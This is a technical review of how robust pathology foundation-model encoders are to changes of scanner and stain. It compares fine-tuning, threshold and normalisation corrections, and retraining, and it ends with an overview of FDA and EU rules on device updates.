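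Random numbers would also score about 0.49, so a low score doesn't show that the embeddings kept their medical information. Bøe and colleagues looked at tiles from the clusters, which seemed to group more by tissue and less by colour. The original encoders had predicted survival less well on outside data, but the team didn't repeat this test after fine-tuning. Two of the three collections came from the same scanning laboratory, so the differences between those two came mainly from staining and tissue preparation. The DoRA adapter takes little compute to train and needs only ordinary slides, but there is much less evidence for it than for SPECTRA.

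### ScanGen keeps the encoder fixed

A developer who can't or doesn't want to change the encoder can apply a similar loss while training the clinical model. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, call their version ScanGen. It places a small network $h$ between the frozen encoder and the slide-level classifier. For two tissue samples $m$ and $n$ and two scanners $s$ and $t$, the loss is

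$$L = (1-\alpha)\,d\big(h(x_m^s),\,h(x_m^t)\big)^2 + \alpha\,\max\big(0,\; r - d(h(x_m^s),\,h(x_n^s))\big)^2$$

where $x$ is an embedding and $d$ is the cosine distance. The first term pulls together two scans of the same sample. The second pushes apart different samples from the same scanner until their distance reaches $r$, which is about 1.

The task was to predict from a lung-cancer slide whether the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. Labels came from 1,144 public slides. The matched scans came from 323 other samples, each scanned on six machines. Of these samples, 54 were used for training and 224 for testing. Carloni and colleagues measured disagreement between scanners by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a sample's logits across scanners divided by the absolute value of their mean.

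| Encoder | Disagreement without ScanGen | Disagreement with ScanGen | AUC without | AUC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.389 | 0.121 | 0.738 | 0.768 |
| UNI | 0.401 | 0.318 | 0.733 | 0.744 |
| Virchow | 0.443 | 0.206 | 0.744 | 0.758 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.450 | 0.414 | 0.736 | 0.770 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.324 | 0.215 | 0.821 | 0.835 |

The models without ScanGen also had the small network, so the improvement came from the loss function and the matched scans rather than from extra weights. But the coefficient of variation is a poor measure of how stable the decisions are. Logits of 0.9 and 1.1 give a coefficient of 0.1. Adding 1 to each logit lowers it to 0.05, although the logits are still 0.2 apart. Counting the patients whose predictions crossed the decision threshold between scans would have been more useful.

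The foundation model was retrained and tested on the same six scanners. In another experiment, training with only three of them still reduced disagreement across all six by 27%. The worst combinations often included both Leica scanners, so a developer who can afford only a few scanners should choose ones that differ.

*Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) also leaves the encoder unchanged and adds its robustness loss while training the clinical model. Each new clinical model therefore has to be trained with matched scans. Changing the encoder avoids this, but it changes every embedding, so existing clinical models have to be retrained before they can use the new encoder.

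### H0-mini

Distillation might also improve robustness. H0-mini, the small copy of H-optimus-0, has 86 million weights and a robustness index about equal to its teacher's in Waiv's measurements (0.814 and 0.811). It handles a change of scanner much better than a change of stain. *DistillPath* (2026) reports that, on PLISM, the matching tile was among H0-mini's five nearest neighbours about 80% of the time when only the scanner differed, 22% when only the stain differed and 11% when both did. Some of the gap between the scanner and stain results is expected because the differently stained tiles show different cells.

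Retrieval compares embeddings only with each other, so it can't reveal the shift in H0-mini's probabilities that Thiringer and colleagues found. A small shift in the embeddings can leave the nearest neighbours unchanged and still raise or lower every patient's score.

*Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* similarly criticizes earlier evaluations of distilled encoders for using measures that don't depend on a threshold. The researchers adapted four foundation models with LoRA and distilled them into small networks. These networks kept the original models' ability to rank cells but not their robustness on an unfamiliar scanner.

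The July recipe raised H0-mini's index to 0.868 and its teacher's to 0.917. A developer who wants a small, robust encoder might therefore do better to fine-tune the teacher first and then distil it, but Waiv's researchers didn't test this.

### Can fine-tuning erase useful biology?

An encoder that ignores every difference between scanners and stains may also ignore differences that matter. SPECTRA reports that retraining worsened results in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5 points on average, in a 32-class test built from TCGA slides. The paper offers two explanations. Each TCGA hospital code is tied to one type of cancer, so the original encoders may have used the hospital as a shortcut, in which case the lower scores are a more accurate measure of performance. Or the retrained encoder may have lost useful information.

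PathoROB's TCGA comparison uses cancers supplied by the same hospitals, so knowing the hospital should help little in identifying the cancer. The share of a tile's neighbours with the same cancer type still fell for all seven encoders, by 1 to 3 percentage points, so fine-tuning may have removed some real information, but not much. A better test would train classifiers on some TCGA hospitals and test them on others. If the fine-tuned encoders did better than the originals, most of what they lost was probably a shortcut.

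The results on slides from another American collection, CPTAC, are also mixed. AUC averaged over 38 tasks rose for every encoder, by 0.009 to 0.038. But for grading squamous-cell lung cancer, AUC fell for all seven encoders, by 0.016 to 0.085. Pathologists judge grade partly by how dark and irregular the nuclei are, which an encoder could confuse with differences in staining or focus. Hospitals may also grade differently, in which case removing information about the hospital would lower the score without losing any biological information. The seven results come from the same patients, so their agreement is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be.

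CPTAC also included the EGFR task, on which SPECTRA lowered AUC for six of seven encoders, by 0.005 to 0.033. ScanGen raised EGFR AUC for all five of its encoders, but the two studies used different patients, so their results aren't directly comparable. A plausible reason for the difference is that ScanGen's small network learns from EGFR labels while learning to ignore the scanner, so training penalises it for discarding features that predict the mutation. SPECTRA's loss includes no diagnoses, so it has no penalty for discarding the features that predict a particular one.

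### Does a better index mean fewer wrong diagnoses?

Grisi and colleagues found that, among encoders not fine-tuned for robustness, a higher index went with smaller losses from shortcuts and, less reliably, at new hospitals. That relationship may weaken once developers train encoders to score well on the index. In Waiv's results on prostate grading, fine-tuning raised every encoder's index but did not consistently improve grading. Weighted kappa rose for five encoders and fell for five, changing by at most 0.008. However, it was already about 0.96 before fine-tuning, which left little room for improvement.

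Calibration can get worse even when classification improves. After SPECTRA's fine-tuning, average calibration error rose for four of seven encoders. The most extreme case was on a breast-tissue dataset with only 132 test images, where the gap between UNI2-h's confidence and its accuracy grew from 8.4 to 23.4 percentage points while its F1 score rose by 2.4 points. The July recipe lowered UNI2-h's average calibration error from 3.7 to 2.5 points on the same benchmark, so retraining doesn't have to make calibration worse.

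Neither study measured what happens to patients' results when the scanner changes. SPECTRA's researchers acknowledge that their evidence concerns embeddings and simple classifiers, not diagnostic accuracy, and Waiv's researchers say the index doesn't directly measure robustness on specific clinical tasks. Researchers could test this directly on Thiringer and colleagues' 384 breast tumours by training the same classifier on an encoder before and after fine-tuning, fixing the threshold on one scanner and counting how many patients' results change on the other four.

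## Correcting a clinical model for a hospital's new scanner

A hospital that buys a clinical model usually can't retrain the encoder inside it, but the hospital and the model's maker can still correct the model for a new scanner, often without confirmed diagnoses. In order of increasing effort, they can move the decision threshold, re-estimate some of the network's internal averages, retrain on unlabelled images from the new scanner, or retrain on labelled ones.

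*Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Gao, Kwon and Ramirez's study of small networks that recognise dividing cells, compares these repairs in the most detail.

### Small networks on an unfamiliar scanner

Gao and colleagues adapted four foundation models (H-optimus-0, Virchow2, UNI and UNI2-h) with LoRA. A slide contains thousands of candidate cells, and the adapted models classify only 80 to 342 cells per second on a workstation. The researchers therefore distilled each model, called the teacher, into a ResNet-18, a network with 11 million weights that classifies about 23,000 cells per second. They also distilled two of the teachers into ConvNeXt-T, a somewhat larger network.

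The images came from 150 breast tumours, 50 from each of the three scanners in Aubreville's table. Experts had marked 1,721 dividing cells and 2,714 look-alikes. The researchers held out one scanner at a time, trained the networks and set their thresholds on the other two, and tested on the one held out. They wrote down their main comparisons and expected results before testing, and they report the five expectations that failed.

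A ResNet-18 trained only on the experts' labels, with no teacher, had an F1 of 0.711 on the unfamiliar scanner, while H-optimus-0 had 0.814. Distillation from H-optimus-0 raised the small network's F1 only to 0.725, and none of the four teachers produced a change distinguishable from zero. But AUC improved from 0.872 to between 0.879 and 0.894, with better teachers producing higher AUCs. The small network had learned some of the teacher's ability to rank cells, but its threshold no longer suited its scores on the new scanner.

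The table shows F1 after each repair, with H-optimus-0 as the teacher.

| Repair | Needed from the new scanner | ResNet-18 | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 0.725 | 0.765 |
| New threshold | about 5 unlabelled images | 0.762 | 0.801 |
| New threshold and new internal averages | about 10 unlabelled images | 0.777 | not applicable |
| Retraining with the teacher | 25 unlabelled images | 0.788 | 0.805 |
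| The teacher itself | nothing | 0.814 | 0.814 |

These results cover one organ and three scanners, and the networks only had to classify cells that experts had already located. On a real slide, software has to find the candidates first. A new scanner could cause the software to miss dividing cells or pick out many more look-alikes, and this experiment would not detect either problem.

### Aligning new scores with old ones

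The simplest way to reset a threshold without labels is to assume that the new scanner's patients are like the old scanner's. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, turned this assumption into a method. It needs the model's scores on a reference set from the old scanner and on a batch of unlabelled images from the new one. If $F_{\text{old}}(s)$ and $F_{\text{new}}(s)$ are the shares of cases with a score of $s$ or less, the corrected score is

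$$s' = F_{\text{old}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{new}}(s)\big)$$

For example, if 95% of the new scanner's scores are below 0.30 and 95% of the old scanner's were below 0.50, a score of 0.30 from the new scanner becomes 0.50. The old threshold then applies. Patients stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change.

The researchers tested the method with a conventional network for finding breast cancer on mammograms. They set its threshold on images from a Hologic machine so that sensitivity equalled specificity. On images from an IMS Giotto machine, alignment raised sensitivity plus specificity minus one from 0.295 to 0.651. On Siemens and GE machines, alignment largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity but hardly changed their sum. Results were stable with 500 exams from the new machine and 1,000 from the old one, and a busy screening site can collect 500 in days.

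Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated a software update by sharpening the images. The program refitted the correction each week to the previous two weeks' exams and recovered quickly. But patients scanned in the first week after an update still get a correction fitted entirely to the old images. A hospital that knows the date of an update could hold back the AI's results until it has enough new exams to refit the correction.

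The method assumes that the new scanner hasn't damaged the ranking and that the disease is as common as before. In the earlier example, a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% flags 18% of patients when 10% have the disease. If the share with the disease doubles, the share flagged should rise to 26%. Alignment would raise the threshold until the model flagged 18% again, as if the increase were a fault. If the scores follow bell curves, sensitivity would fall to about 77%.

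The 2024 survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* lists the same method as a way to detect prevalence shift. This works only if the scanner hasn't changed. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear. If the hospital knows the new prevalence, it can resample the reference set to match.

### Why prevalence estimators fail

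Other methods make the opposite assumption, that prevalence may have changed but diseased and healthy patients each look the same to the model as before. One of them starts from the share of patients flagged, $f$, and uses the sensitivity and specificity measured on the old scanner to estimate the prevalence $\pi$:

$$f = \pi \cdot \text{sens} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{spec}) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi = \frac{f - (1-\text{spec})}{\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1}$$

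It then adjusts every predicted probability to the estimated prevalence.

In the one-unit example, half the patients had the disease, but the new scanner's lower logits cut the share flagged from 50% to 26%. The formula still uses the old scanner's sensitivity and specificity, both 84%, so it gives a prevalence of 15%. The correction then lowers the predictions further, which worsens the original error. If the predictions were well calibrated on the old scanner, the correction cuts sensitivity from 50% to about 19%.

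The same thing happened on the Hamamatsu S360, one of the scanners that Gao and colleagues tested. There, 35% of the marked cells were dividing, but the ResNet-18 distilled from H-optimus-0 classified only 21% as positive. Three estimators put the true share even lower, at 4% to 9%. On the Hamamatsu XR, where the network classified too many cells as positive, the estimators overestimated the share.

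The 2024 test by Roschewitz and colleagues for identifying dataset shift also estimates prevalence from the model's outputs, but that estimate is probably not safe for setting a new threshold.

### An offset fitted to the teacher

Gao and colleagues avoid both assumptions by using the foundation model as a reference. The small network and the teacher both process the same unlabelled cells from the new scanner. For each cell $x$, the network gives a logit $z(x)$ and the teacher a probability $q(x)$. The method adds one number $b$ to all the network's logits, chosen to make its probabilities agree with the teacher's as closely as possible:

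$$\hat{b} = \arg\min_b \; -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x \in U}\Big[q(x)\ln\sigma(z(x)+b) + (1-q(x))\ln\big(1-\sigma(z(x)+b)\big)\Big]$$

Here $U$ is the set of unlabelled cells, $|U|$ is their number and $\sigma$ converts a logit into a probability. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives a simpler condition:

$$\sum_{x \in U}\sigma(z(x)+b) = \sum_{x \in U} q(x)$$

The best offset therefore makes the network's average probability equal the teacher's. Suppose the network gives three cells logits of −2, −1 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.12, 0.27 and 0.73, with an average of 0.37. The teacher gives the same cells probabilities of 0.15, 0.60 and 0.90, with an average of 0.55. Adding an offset of 1 to each logit raises the network's probabilities to 0.27, 0.50 and 0.88, which also average 0.55. The software then labels a cell positive if its corrected probability reaches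 the teacher's threshold.

This single number raised the ResNet-18's F1 from 0.725 to 0.762, the same F1 as with a threshold chosen using the new scanner's labels. Most of the gain came on the S360, where F1 rose from 0.639 to 0.717. On the Aperio CS2, where the old threshold already suited the network, F1 stayed at 0.798.

The researchers also varied the proportion of dividing cells by removing dividing cells or look-alikes at random. F1 depends on that proportion, so the results in the table are comparable only within a column.

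| Method for setting the ResNet-18's threshold | Original share of dividing cells | 20% dividing | 60% dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old threshold | 0.725 | 0.609 | 0.784 |
| Score alignment | 0.760 | 0.566 | 0.771 |
| Prevalence formula above | 0.545 | 0.410 | 0.720 |
| Offset from the teacher | 0.762 | 0.646 | 0.832 |
| Threshold chosen with labels | 0.762 | 0.666 | 0.842 |

Score alignment was almost as good as the teacher's offset while prevalence stayed the same, but after either change in prevalence, it was worse than making no correction.

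The offset depends on the teacher being reliable on the new scanner, but Thiringer and colleagues found that the probabilities from classifiers built on frozen foundation models can also shift. H-optimus-0 estimated prevalence only roughly, classifying 47% of the S360's cells as positive when 35% were dividing. UNI had an unusually low threshold and classified too many cells as positive, so its offset raised the ResNet-18's F1 only from 0.716 to 0.720.

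A hospital also needs access to a teacher model, but only once per scanner. If its clinical model already runs directly on the foundation model, there may be no better model to copy, and the hospital would then have to use score alignment or labels.

### A few labelled cases

A hospital with representative labeled cases can choose the threshold that gives the best results on them, without assuming anything about prevalence or relying on a teacher. With only a handful of cases, however, the chosen threshold may fit them by chance. The table compares the ResNet-18's F1 when the researchers used the same new images with and without their labels. Each image contains about 30 marked cells, and the old threshold gave an F1 of 0.725.

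| Images | Threshold chosen from labels | Offset from the teacher, no labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.646 | 0.740 |
| 2 | 0.734 | 0.755 |
| 5 | 0.743 | 0.757 |
| 10 | 0.760 | 0.762 |
| 25 | 0.762 | 0.762 |

Adjusting the threshold with one labelled image would have left the hospital worse off than not changing it, but using ten worked about as well as using the teacher. Those ten images contain about 300 cells, over a third of them dividing. A model that gives one answer per patient gets only one label from each patient, so collecting 100 positive cases of an uncommon disease could take months.

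Wen, Rosen and colleagues (2026), in *Tempering and Few-Shot Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, report that both methods make measurements from slides more reproducible across scanners. Tempering usually means dividing every logit by a constant $T$, while few-shot calibration fits a correction to a small number of examples. The two can solve different problems. Dividing by $T$ makes predictions less extreme if the model is overconfident, but a negative logit stays negative, so no patient crosses a threshold of 50%. If a scanner has lowered all the scores, the correction also needs an offset:

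$$z' = \frac{z}{T} + b$$

When Gao and colleagues fitted both numbers to the teacher's predictions, F1 was 0.760, compared with 0.762 for the offset alone. On these scanners, the main problem was that the scores were shifted up or down, rather than that their spread was wrong. A hospital that gives doctors a probability as well as a decision may still need to fit both numbers, since F1 doesn't measure calibration.

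### New averages inside the network

A threshold can't improve the ranking, so further gains require a change inside the network. Many convolutional networks, including ResNet-18, contain batch normalisation layers. Each of these layers standardises a feature $x$ using its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in the training images, then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

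Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, proposed replacing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with their values in the new images. Their method, AdaBN, needs no labels and changes no learned weights. If a scanner turns every value $x$ into $ax + d$, with $a$ positive, the mean becomes $a\mu + d$ and the standard deviation $a\sigma$. The new averages then remove the scanner's effect exactly:

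$$\frac{(ax+d) - (a\mu+d)}{a\sigma} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Li and colleagues assume that the weights store information about the classes, while the averages store the characteristics of the image source. In support, they showed that a linear classifier could use the averages to identify almost perfectly which collection a batch of photographs came from. But replacing the averages raised mean accuracy on a standard set of office objects only from 75.5% to 76.7%, so differences in the averages don't necessarily cause many errors.

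Their assumption fails when the patients change along with the scanner. Suppose a feature is 1 for dividing cells and 0 for all others. If 40% of cells are dividing, a dividing cell has a standardised value of 1.2. If only 10% are dividing, re-estimating the averages raises that value to 3.0, even though the cell and the scanner are the same. As with ComBat, a correction that looks only at averages can't separate the effects of the equipment from those of the disease.

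Gao and colleagues raised F1 from 0.725 to 0.772 with AdaBN alone, and to 0.777 by adding the teacher's threshold offset. When the offset was applied first, it added 0.037 and AdaBN added 0.015. The two repairs overlap because updating the model's internal averages with AdaBN also shifts its scores. Averaged over both orders, the offset added 0.021 and AdaBN added 0.031. Together, these gains equal 51% of the 0.103 by which H-optimus-0 outperformed the ResNet-18 with no teacher. The corresponding shares were 56% for Virchow2 and 75% for UNI2-h. UNI's advantage was too small to divide reliably.

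AdaBN needs more images than the offset does. It lowered F1 to 0.715 with one image, matched the offset with five and outperformed it with ten. It also doesn't work for networks such as ConvNeXt-T, which uses layer normalisation. Layer normalisation calculates its averages afresh for each image, so there are no stored values to replace. Most pathology foundation models are vision transformers and have the same limitation.

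### Training the network to be more confident

TENT goes one step further than AdaBN by also adjusting $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which make up less than 1% of a network's weights. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, train them on unlabelled images to minimise the entropy of the predictions:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. With two classes, a prediction of 60% has an entropy of 0.67 and one of 90% has an entropy of 0.33, so training pushes predictions away from 50%. The method works if the network's more confident predictions are usually right. On photographs with artificial blur, noise and other damage, new averages alone gave an error rate of 49.9%, and TENT lowered it to 44.0%.

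If most of a network's predictions are wrong, TENT makes the network more confident in them without correcting them. A network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of house numbers in street photographs, and TENT raised the error to 79.8%. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) reports that training on very uncertain images can hurt performance and that errors can accumulate as the network keeps adapting.

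TENT added only 0.005 to AdaBN's F1 on the dividing cells. When Gao and colleagues made each training step ten times larger, F1 fell from 0.772 to 0.726, almost back to where it started. A hospital without labels could not directly tell that it had chosen the wrong step size. TENT also pushes predictions towards 0% or 100% whether or not the evidence justifies it, so anyone who relies on the probabilities should check their calibration afterwards.

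### Retraining on unlabelled images

The next repair changes all the small network's weights. Gao and colleagues repeated the distillation with unlabelled cells from the new scanner added to the training set, using the teacher's predictions and features as targets. This gave the ResNet-18 an F1 of 0.788.

They ran a version without any foundation model to find out whether the improvement came from the teacher or the new images. The targets for the new cells were the averaged predictions of ten ordinary ResNet-18 networks, each corrected with AdaBN. The retrained ResNet-18 reached an F1 of 0.769, so most of the improvement over 0.711 came from the images. The teacher mattered more for ConvNeXt-T, which reached 0.805 with it and 0.775 without it.

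Retraining assumes that the teacher's predictions used as targets are mostly right on the new scanner. If, for example, the teacher consistently mistakes out-of-focus cells for dividing ones, the small network will learn the same mistake. Comparing the two models would not reveal the error, because they would agree.

For the ResNet-18, retraining may not be worth the trouble. AdaBN, TENT and the offset together reached an F1 of 0.784, and the difference from retraining, about 0.005, could be chance. ConvNeXt-T also gained little from retraining once it had the offset from H-optimus-0 (0.801 to 0.805), but it gained more with Virchow2 as the teacher (0.789 to 0.805). With Virchow2 as its teacher, the retrained ConvNeXt-T matched Virchow2's own F1 and ran 62 times as fast.

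Checking a retrained network is a bigger obstacle than computing power. Each one is a new model, so somebody has to make sure that it works on the new scanner and still works on the old one. Training all 936 networks in the study took about 22 hours of training time on one graphics card.

### Retraining on labelled images

Training on labelled images from the new scanner can correct the model's representation of the disease as well as its threshold. Some of the images can come from elsewhere, since Chai and colleagues improved several sarcoma classifiers at many hospitals by adding 121 outside slides to their training set. The method assumes that the new labels follow the same rules as the old ones. The new images should include both healthy and diseased patients, so that the model doesn't learn to use the scanner as a shortcut for diagnosis, and the training set should keep some images from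 the old scanner.

Collecting new labels for every scanner takes a lot of expert time. *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners* (2025) calls fine-tuning for each site impractical and investigates calibrating the scanner instead, using a slide whose colours a laboratory instrument has measured. This approach could standardise a scanner's colours for every clinical model at once, but not its sharpness or the laboratory's stain.

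### Retraining only the part that depends on the device

Another way to reduce the labelling is to divide the model so that only one part has to change. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system, built at DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. It classifies OCT scans by how urgently the patient needs to see a specialist.

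The first network turns the scan into a map that assigns each point to one of 15 classes, such as a retinal layer, fluid or an artefact of the scan. The second network receives only this map and recommends one of four levels of referral, from urgent to observation only. To train the first network, experts outlined the tissues in about three of the 128 slices in each of 877 scans from a Topcon machine. Training the second network took 14,884 scans with referral labels.

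On 997 new patients, the system's recommendation was wrong for 5.5%, about the same as the two best of eight human experts. On 116 patients scanned with a Spectralis machine from another manufacturer, Heidelberg Engineering, it was wrong for 46.6%. The first network had labelled unfamiliar patterns in the images as extra retinal layers, so the second network received inaccurate maps.

Experts outlined tissues in 527 slices from 152 Spectralis scans. The team retrained the first network on these and the Topcon scans, and left the second network unchanged. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or four wrong recommendations in 116. With so few patients, the true rate could be as high as about 9%, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

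On a third machine, a Zeiss Cirrus, the original system was wrong for 16.4% of 61 scans. Retraining the first network with only six outlined scans lowered the rate to 9.8%, or from ten errors to six. This is much weaker evidence because the numbers are so small.

The kind of label matters as much as the number. The team had to follow patients' records to establish the correct referral, but an expert can outline tissue as soon as a scanner produces its first images. The Spectralis result is also rare direct evidence of how many new labels a model needs after a change of scanner. The team brought the error rate back to its old level with 527 outlined slices and no new diagnoses.

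Dividing the system did not reduce accuracy on the Topcon machine, where a single network that went straight from scan to referral also had an error rate of 5.5%. To show that the division reduces the number of labels needed, one would have to retrain the single network on labelled Spectralis scans too and compare the two.

The second network can work unchanged only if the map contains everything the diagnosis depends on. De Fauw and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may need more than one label per point, for example when the diagnosis depends on fine texture. Disease can also make the map harder to draw. *Validation of Deep Learning–Based Automatic Retinal Layer Segmentation Algorithms* (2024), which tested networks on two OCT devices, reports that drusen, the deposits typical of age-related macular degeneration, change the thickness and brightness of the layer the software must outline.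 The network for a new device therefore needs examples from diseased eyes as well as healthy ones.

With a pathology foundation model, the encoder and classifier can similarly stay fixed while a small correction between them makes the new scanner's embeddings resemble the old one's. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) describes how to learn this correction from a control slide scanned on both machines, without any diagnoses. On the SCORPION dataset, the correction reduced the distance between two scanners' embeddings of the same tissue by 16.3 to 38.5%, depending on the encoder and the test. Simpler corrections did about as well in some settings, and for one encoder, Prost40M, a single linear formula reduced the distance more.

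Shortening a scanner's offset $d$ doesn't guarantee more stable diagnoses. The offset changes the classifier's score by $w \cdot d$, and a correction that removes a third of $d$'s length could remove all of that change or none of it, depending on the direction of what remains.

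## Approval, version changes and monitoring

A device maker that knows how to fix its product for a new scanner may still need a regulator's permission to release the fix. Someone also has to notice the fault, and the people who could notice it often lack the information to explain it.

### Who can see a flaw and who can fix it

| | Usually knows | Usually doesn't know | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
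| Foundation-model developer | the pretraining data | which products contain the encoder | the encoder |
| Device maker | the encoder's version, the classifier's training data, the threshold | the full pretraining data, each hospital's scanner settings | the classifier, the threshold, the choice of encoder |
| Hospital | its scanners, their updates and, eventually, its patients' diagnoses | which encoder the product contains | its scanners, and whether to use the product |

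Suppose a developer discovers, a year after releasing an encoder, that the encoder gives blurred tiles from one scanner model much the same embeddings as tumour tissue. The developer can release a better version, but if anyone could download the weights, the developer may not know which products use them. A device maker who hears of the flaw has to find out whether it affects their product, because that depends on the product's classifier. The hospital that owns the scanner has probably never heard of the encoder.

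If the product contains its own copy of the encoder's weights, a new version of the encoder changes nothing. This protects the hospital from unexpected changes, but the flaw stays until the maker updates the product. If the product instead sends images to the developer's server, the developer could change the encoder without notice. The consultancy Innolitics proposed to FDA in 2024 that makers repeat a fixed performance test every night to catch unannounced changes, as it recounts in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). For an image encoder, a simpler check is to send the same few images each night and compare the embeddings with stored ones.

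### A new encoder behind an old classifier

Training determines what each number in an encoder's embedding represents, so the 17th number may represent something different in a new version. UNI produces 1,024 numbers per tile and UNI2-h produces 1,536, so a classifier built for one would stop with an error if given the other's embeddings. Virchow and Virchow2 can both produce 2,560, so a classifier built for Virchow would accept Virchow2's embeddings without an error and return meaningless scores.

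Even if the new version's embeddings differed from the old ones only by a rotation $R$, the old classifier would compute $w \cdot Rz$ instead of $w \cdot z$. In two dimensions, with $w = (2, 0)$, a tumour tile at $(1, 0.2)$ scores 2. After a quarter turn, the tile is at $(-0.2, 1)$ and scores −0.4. If the embedding has $n$ independent entries with equal spread, the correlation between old and new scores after a random rotation is typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.02 for 2,560 entries.

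The maker therefore has to retrain the classifier on its labelled cases, set a new threshold and repeat the validation. There is a shortcut, which is to run both encoders on the same unlabelled tiles and find the matrix $M$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert M z_i^{\text{new}} - z_i^{\text{old}} \rVert^2$$

The old classifier can then use $Mz^{\text{new}}$. A single slide can supply tens of thousands of tiles, so there are enough images to fit $M$. But $M$ is fitted to reproduce the old embeddings, including their flaws. If the maker changed encoders to remove a scanner's trace, $M$ will restore as much of the trace as it can still predict from the new embeddings.

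Even a better encoder will move some patients' scores across the threshold. Before release, the maker should run both versions on the same archived cases and count how many results change in each direction for each scanner. The hospital also needs a record of the product and encoder versions, the threshold, and the scanner's model and software version for each result, so that it can find the affected patients when somebody reports a flaw.

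### Rules in the United States

The FDA reviews the finished device for a stated use, which can include specific equipment, such as the two scanners listed for ArteraAI Breast. A hospital that uses an unlisted scanner is using the device outside its cleared use. The maker generally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

A predetermined change control plan lets a maker agree on some changes with FDA in advance, so it doesn't need a new submission for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) is the main guidance. FDA reissued it on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The plan describes the changes, sets out how the maker will make and test them, and assesses their impact. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*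 adds that the assessment has to cover the changes individually and in combination, and that each new version needs a new device identifier. Artera's prostate cancer program, which FDA authorised in 2025, has such a plan for adding scanners.

Adding a scanner suits this route because the maker can specify the slides, the test and the pass mark beforehand. It is much harder to write a plan for whatever encoder a foundation-model developer releases next.

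FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on the lifecycle of AI devices comes closer to addressing inherited flaws. It recommends that makers explain any pretrained model they used, including its training data and where they got it, and that they describe how they will monitor performance after release. The guidance still seems to be a draft. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the lower-priority B-list for the year that ended in September 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that FDA has again made AI guidance a priority for fiscal 2027, though the prioritized guidance may be a different document.

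In August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that deals directly with foundation models. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and comments closed on 19 October. In it, FDA asks what should happen when a third party updates the foundation model inside a device. The options range from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the update takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

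The paper covers only generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. A federal health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, but none with generative AI. FDA had cleared Aidoc's CT program by then, so it evidently doesn't count a classifier built on a foundation model as generative. Any rules that kept the paper's current scope would therefore not cover most of the products in the preceding sections.

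*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) identifies a gap that affects every kind of AI device. Under FDA's quality rules, a design change after release triggers new testing, but performance can drift without a design change, for a reason as ordinary as a hospital buying a new scanner. The rules also require device makers to control their suppliers, where appropriate through a written agreement that the supplier will announce changes, but a maker that downloaded free model weights may have no supplier to sign such an agreement.

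The device maker is responsible for acting on flaws found after sale. It must report a malfunction to FDA within 30 days if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. If it corrects devices already in use to reduce a risk to health, it must report the correction within ten working days. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but they can choose whether to report malfunctions. A foundation-model developer that doesn't make devices has none of these duties.

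### Rules in the European Union

The Medical Device Regulation covers radiology software, and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation covers software that analyses tissue slides or blood. Most diagnostic AI needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities appoint to assess devices. Makers have to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner in the gravest cases. They also have to report a significant rise in less serious incidents, which could include an increase in false alarms after a scanner update.

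The Medical Device Regulation requires a new device identifier when a software change alters performance or the interpretation of data, and it gives new or modified algorithms as an example. Replacing the encoder would therefore normally require a new identifier. But the identifier only shows that the product has changed, and a hospital can't use it to look up the encoder.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI devices that need a notified body's approval. Their makers will have to meet standards for training data, accuracy, robustness and record-keeping. Hospitals will have to monitor the systems and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

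These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new dates, according to the European Parliament, are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Medical devices, including software-only devices, belong to the second group. Systems on sale before the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a new encoder could bring an old product under the AI Act.

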